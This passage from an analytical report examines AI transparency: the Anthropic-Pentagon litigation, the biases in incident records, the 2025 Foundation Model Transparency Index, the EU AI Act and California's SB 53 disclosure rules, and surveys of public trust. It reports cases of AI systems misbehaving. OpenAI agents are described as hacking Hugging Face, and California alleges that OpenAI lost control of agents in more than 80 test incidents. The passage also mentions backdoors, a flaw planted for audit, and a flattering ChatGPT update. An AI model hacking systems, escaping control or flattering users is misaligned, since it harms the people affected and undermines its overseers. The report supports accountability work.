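**The position in late 2026.** The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive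 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

More disclosure would probably not have prevented the dispute, because both sides knew the restrictions and disagreed about who should set them. Opacity made the suspicion harder to resolve. Anthropic could give evidence that it had no access to the military's copies, but no supplier can yet prove that a large language model contains no hidden behaviour.

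### How a fault gets into the record

A single case can refute a general claim. The GPT-4o update, for instance, showed that good test scores, a trial with users and expert review can together fail to catch a harmful change in a model's manner. Case reports are much less useful for estimating how common each kind of fault is, because a fault enters the record only if somebody notices it, connects it with the model and makes it public.

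Case reports can greatly overstate the share of harmful changes that are conspicuous, because users notice those more often. Suppose developers make 100 conspicuous harmful changes and 100 subtle ones, and users notice 90 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 5 per cent of the subtle ones. The record will contain 90 conspicuous cases and 5 subtle ones. A reader would conclude that about 95 per cent of harmful changes are conspicuous, when the true figure is half.

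The same effect makes faults look shorter-lived than they are. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and xAI explained the edit to Grok within two days, but ChatGPT had millions of users and Grok's answers were public. The families in the Netherlands each saw only their own case, and it took years to establish that they had a common problem. Faults that do slight harm to scattered people may never be recorded. A well-made backdoor is the extreme case, since its owner has good reason to use it sparingly.

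The record also doesn't show how often nothing went wrong. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and publicly withdrew this one. We can't calculate a failure rate from that, because nobody knows whether the other updates had flaws that users missed or mistook for the model's normal behaviour. Counts of malicious downloads have the same gap.

Much of what is known about these cases comes from the developers. OpenAI described its own tests and its own mistake, and only xAI could say that the edit to Grok was unauthorised. Both accounts may be accurate, but outsiders could not check them against the training records or the log of edits. OpenAI's account is more believable because the company admitted to ignoring its testers, which was against its own interest. xAI blamed an unnamed employee, which was convenient for the company whether or not it was true. Legal duties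 to report serious incidents could bring more of them to light, but somebody would still need to check the developers' reports.

Court cases provide a partial check, because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors and a judge can demand documents. Judge Lin could see that the government's case rested on four pages, and read the emails that contradicted it. But the finding that Anthropic cannot access the military's copies of Claude rests on the company's own evidence. The government did not challenge that evidence, although it had the copies and could have done so.

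## Surveys of what developers disclose, and the laws that require it

Outsiders depend on developers for most of what they know about a model, and developers largely choose what to publish. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much developers publish. The researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100 on its disclosures about its flagship foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

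### How the Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Some relate directly to problems that auditors and users have met in practice. For instance, a company earns a point for publishing its system prompt and another for saying whether it serves customers a compressed copy of the model.

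The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out. Two researchers then judged each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

Scores depend partly on how much effort a company makes. Companies could respond to their first scores, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Searching for published information is also unreliable. For the six companies that did not report, an AI agent found information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators each, but it missed information on eight.

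### The December 2025 results

The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The scored models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and developers have since replaced many of them.

Companies were far more open about their rules for customers than about how they had built their models:

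| Area | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and for what products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release and updates | 69% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers' own products | 75% |

Outsiders often cannot check what companies publish, even when companies publish a lot. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the task, so a buyer cannot tell how well the published scores reflect the model's abilities. Only four companies tested for risks before release and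 published the results with the model.

Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, computing power is a competitive advantage, and disclosing a risk could help somebody sue. But IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, so companies can disclose them. IBM probably risked less by disclosing than the leading laboratories would, since it sells mainly to businesses and estimates that its model cost only $10 million to build.

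### How much of the fall is real

Much of the 17-point fall came from scoring different companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, which pulled the overall average down from 49 to 41. The other three points came from the departure of five developers whose 2024 scores averaged about 63.

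The criteria changed too. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are the same as in 2024. Some are stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it trained the model for. A company's score could therefore fall in 2025 even if it disclosed the same information as before.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The decline matters because companies often disclose information for the first time in these reports.

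The six-point fall among the nine returning companies is therefore weak evidence of growing secrecy, but specific cases are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

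### What a high score leaves out

The Index rewards disclosure regardless of content, so a company earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. All indicators count equally, so disclosing water use is worth as much as disclosing the overlap between training data and tests. IBM's score of 95 means that a hospital could look up a great deal about IBM's model, but the score does not show whether the model is fit to read scans, and no indicator could reveal a backdoor that IBM had not found.

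A company with a lower score may still have a model that is easier to examine. DeepSeek scored 32 and Anthropic scored 46, but anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's model and run white-box tests on them, which outsiders can't do with Claude. Stanford HAI therefore distinguishes openness, which means releasing the weights, from transparency about a company's practices.

Releasing a model's weights leaves much of its history undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In Anthropic's blind audit, only the teams that could search the training data found the hidden flaw. Training data is therefore among the most useful things to show an auditor, but companies disclose less about its properties than about anything else.

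### What the law requires, and who gets to see it

Since 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have required some of the disclosures that companies had been free to withhold. They send different information to different people:

| Source of the duty | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | The public |
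| | Technical documents on training and testing | Regulators, on request |
| | The model's abilities and limits | Businesses that build it into their products |
| | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models | The European Commission and, where relevant, national regulators |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public |
| | Assessments of catastrophic risk, and critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
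| EU data protection law | An explanation of an automated decision | The person affected |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began to apply in August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or order it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request access to source code, so its experts could see far more than a customer can.

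Separate duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Suppliers will have to tell the organisations that use these systems how accurate the systems are and when they are likely to fail. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model may have to negotiate for this information.

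California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lets the largest developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The four duties in the table come from Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). A separate California law, summarised by CalMatters, requires developers to post documentation about their training data. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models.

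Outsiders can check a company against the framework it publishes. In its framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, found no such tiers for the models released since. OpenAI says it is confident it complies with the law, and points to assessments it has published under a different framework. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the promise and the later reports.

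In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the most prominent incident of SB 53's first year. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law as enacted, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

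In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court. No outsider could have learned of the alleged incidents by testing OpenAI's models, because the incidents happened inside the company.

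In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what that means in case C-203/22. The agency must give her an understandable description of the procedure it actually applied to her data, and a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

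That kind of explanation is like rerunning a model with one input changed. It could help the customer correct a mistake or improve her chances, but it would not show whether the agency treats one group worse than another.

### The case against publishing everything

Some disclosures help attackers. If a tax authority announced that it examines every claim for expenses above £5,000, dishonest taxpayers would claim £4,990. Publishing a model's weights lets an attacker calculate which small changes to an input will alter the output. But secrecy also hides a model's weaknesses from independent researchers who might report them, and it cannot stop an attacker from finding them by trial and error.

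The risk also depends on how much detail a company discloses. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their weights from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company can disclose this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and even explanations to customers can reveal them. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of ten factors plus a constant. The formula has 11 unknown numbers, so a competitor who collected the data and exact scores of 11 suitably different applicants could usually work it out. Copying a large neural network would take far more information, and far more still if the lender revealed only whether it had accepted each applicant.

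In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Another objection, supported by good evidence, is that disclosure produces paperwork that informs nobody. Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that omits basic facts, such as the model's size. Few people would read a thousand-page account of a model's training, and fewer could tell whether it was true. But a short document can help a great deal when it reaches someone who can act on it, as a list of inputs could have for the Dutch benefits model and Epic's first sepsis model.

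Giving vetted auditors access answers much of the objection about attackers and some of the one about paperwork. Auditors can examine weights and training data under a duty of confidentiality, and they have the skill to use what they see. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. IBM is the only company in the Index that already lets outside parties such as auditors see its training data.

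Private audits require the public to trust the auditor instead of the developer, because the public cannot check confidential findings. An auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Even auditors with deep access miss many planted flaws. A reasonable compromise is to publish who carried out the audit, what access they had, what they tested and what they concluded, while keeping the weights and any exploitable details private.

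ZwillGen points out that California's SB 53 does not require the annual outside audits included in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own precautions while giving the state ways to check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. If the allegations about OpenAI's 80 incidents are true, the state's checks are currently the weaker part of this arrangement.

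### What surveys of public trust measure

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10 per cent were more excited, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The question covers AI in general, so someone who worries about fake videos but trusts their satellite navigation has to give a single answer for both.

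An international survey came closer to measuring trust. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They treated trust as a willingness to rely on what an AI system produces and to share information with it. Overall, 46 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones. People in both groups of countries can use many of the same chatbots, so differences in model quality probably do not explain most of that gap. Experience of technology, hopes for the economy and confidence in institutions could all affect the answers.

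Neither survey measured trustworthiness, because neither compared people's answers with how well any system performed. With a larger sample, they would only measure the same feeling more precisely, and Pew's sample is already large enough to put the national figure within about two percentage points. To learn whether trust is justified, researchers would have to ask about a particular system and task, then compare the answers with the system's error rate. Few respondents could know that rate themselves. A patient usually cannot tell whether a hospital's sepsis model missed somebody, and users at first seemed to like the ChatGPT update that flattered them.

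In the international survey, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. A government could raise public trust through advertising alone, and more people might then skip the checks that catch a model's mistakes.
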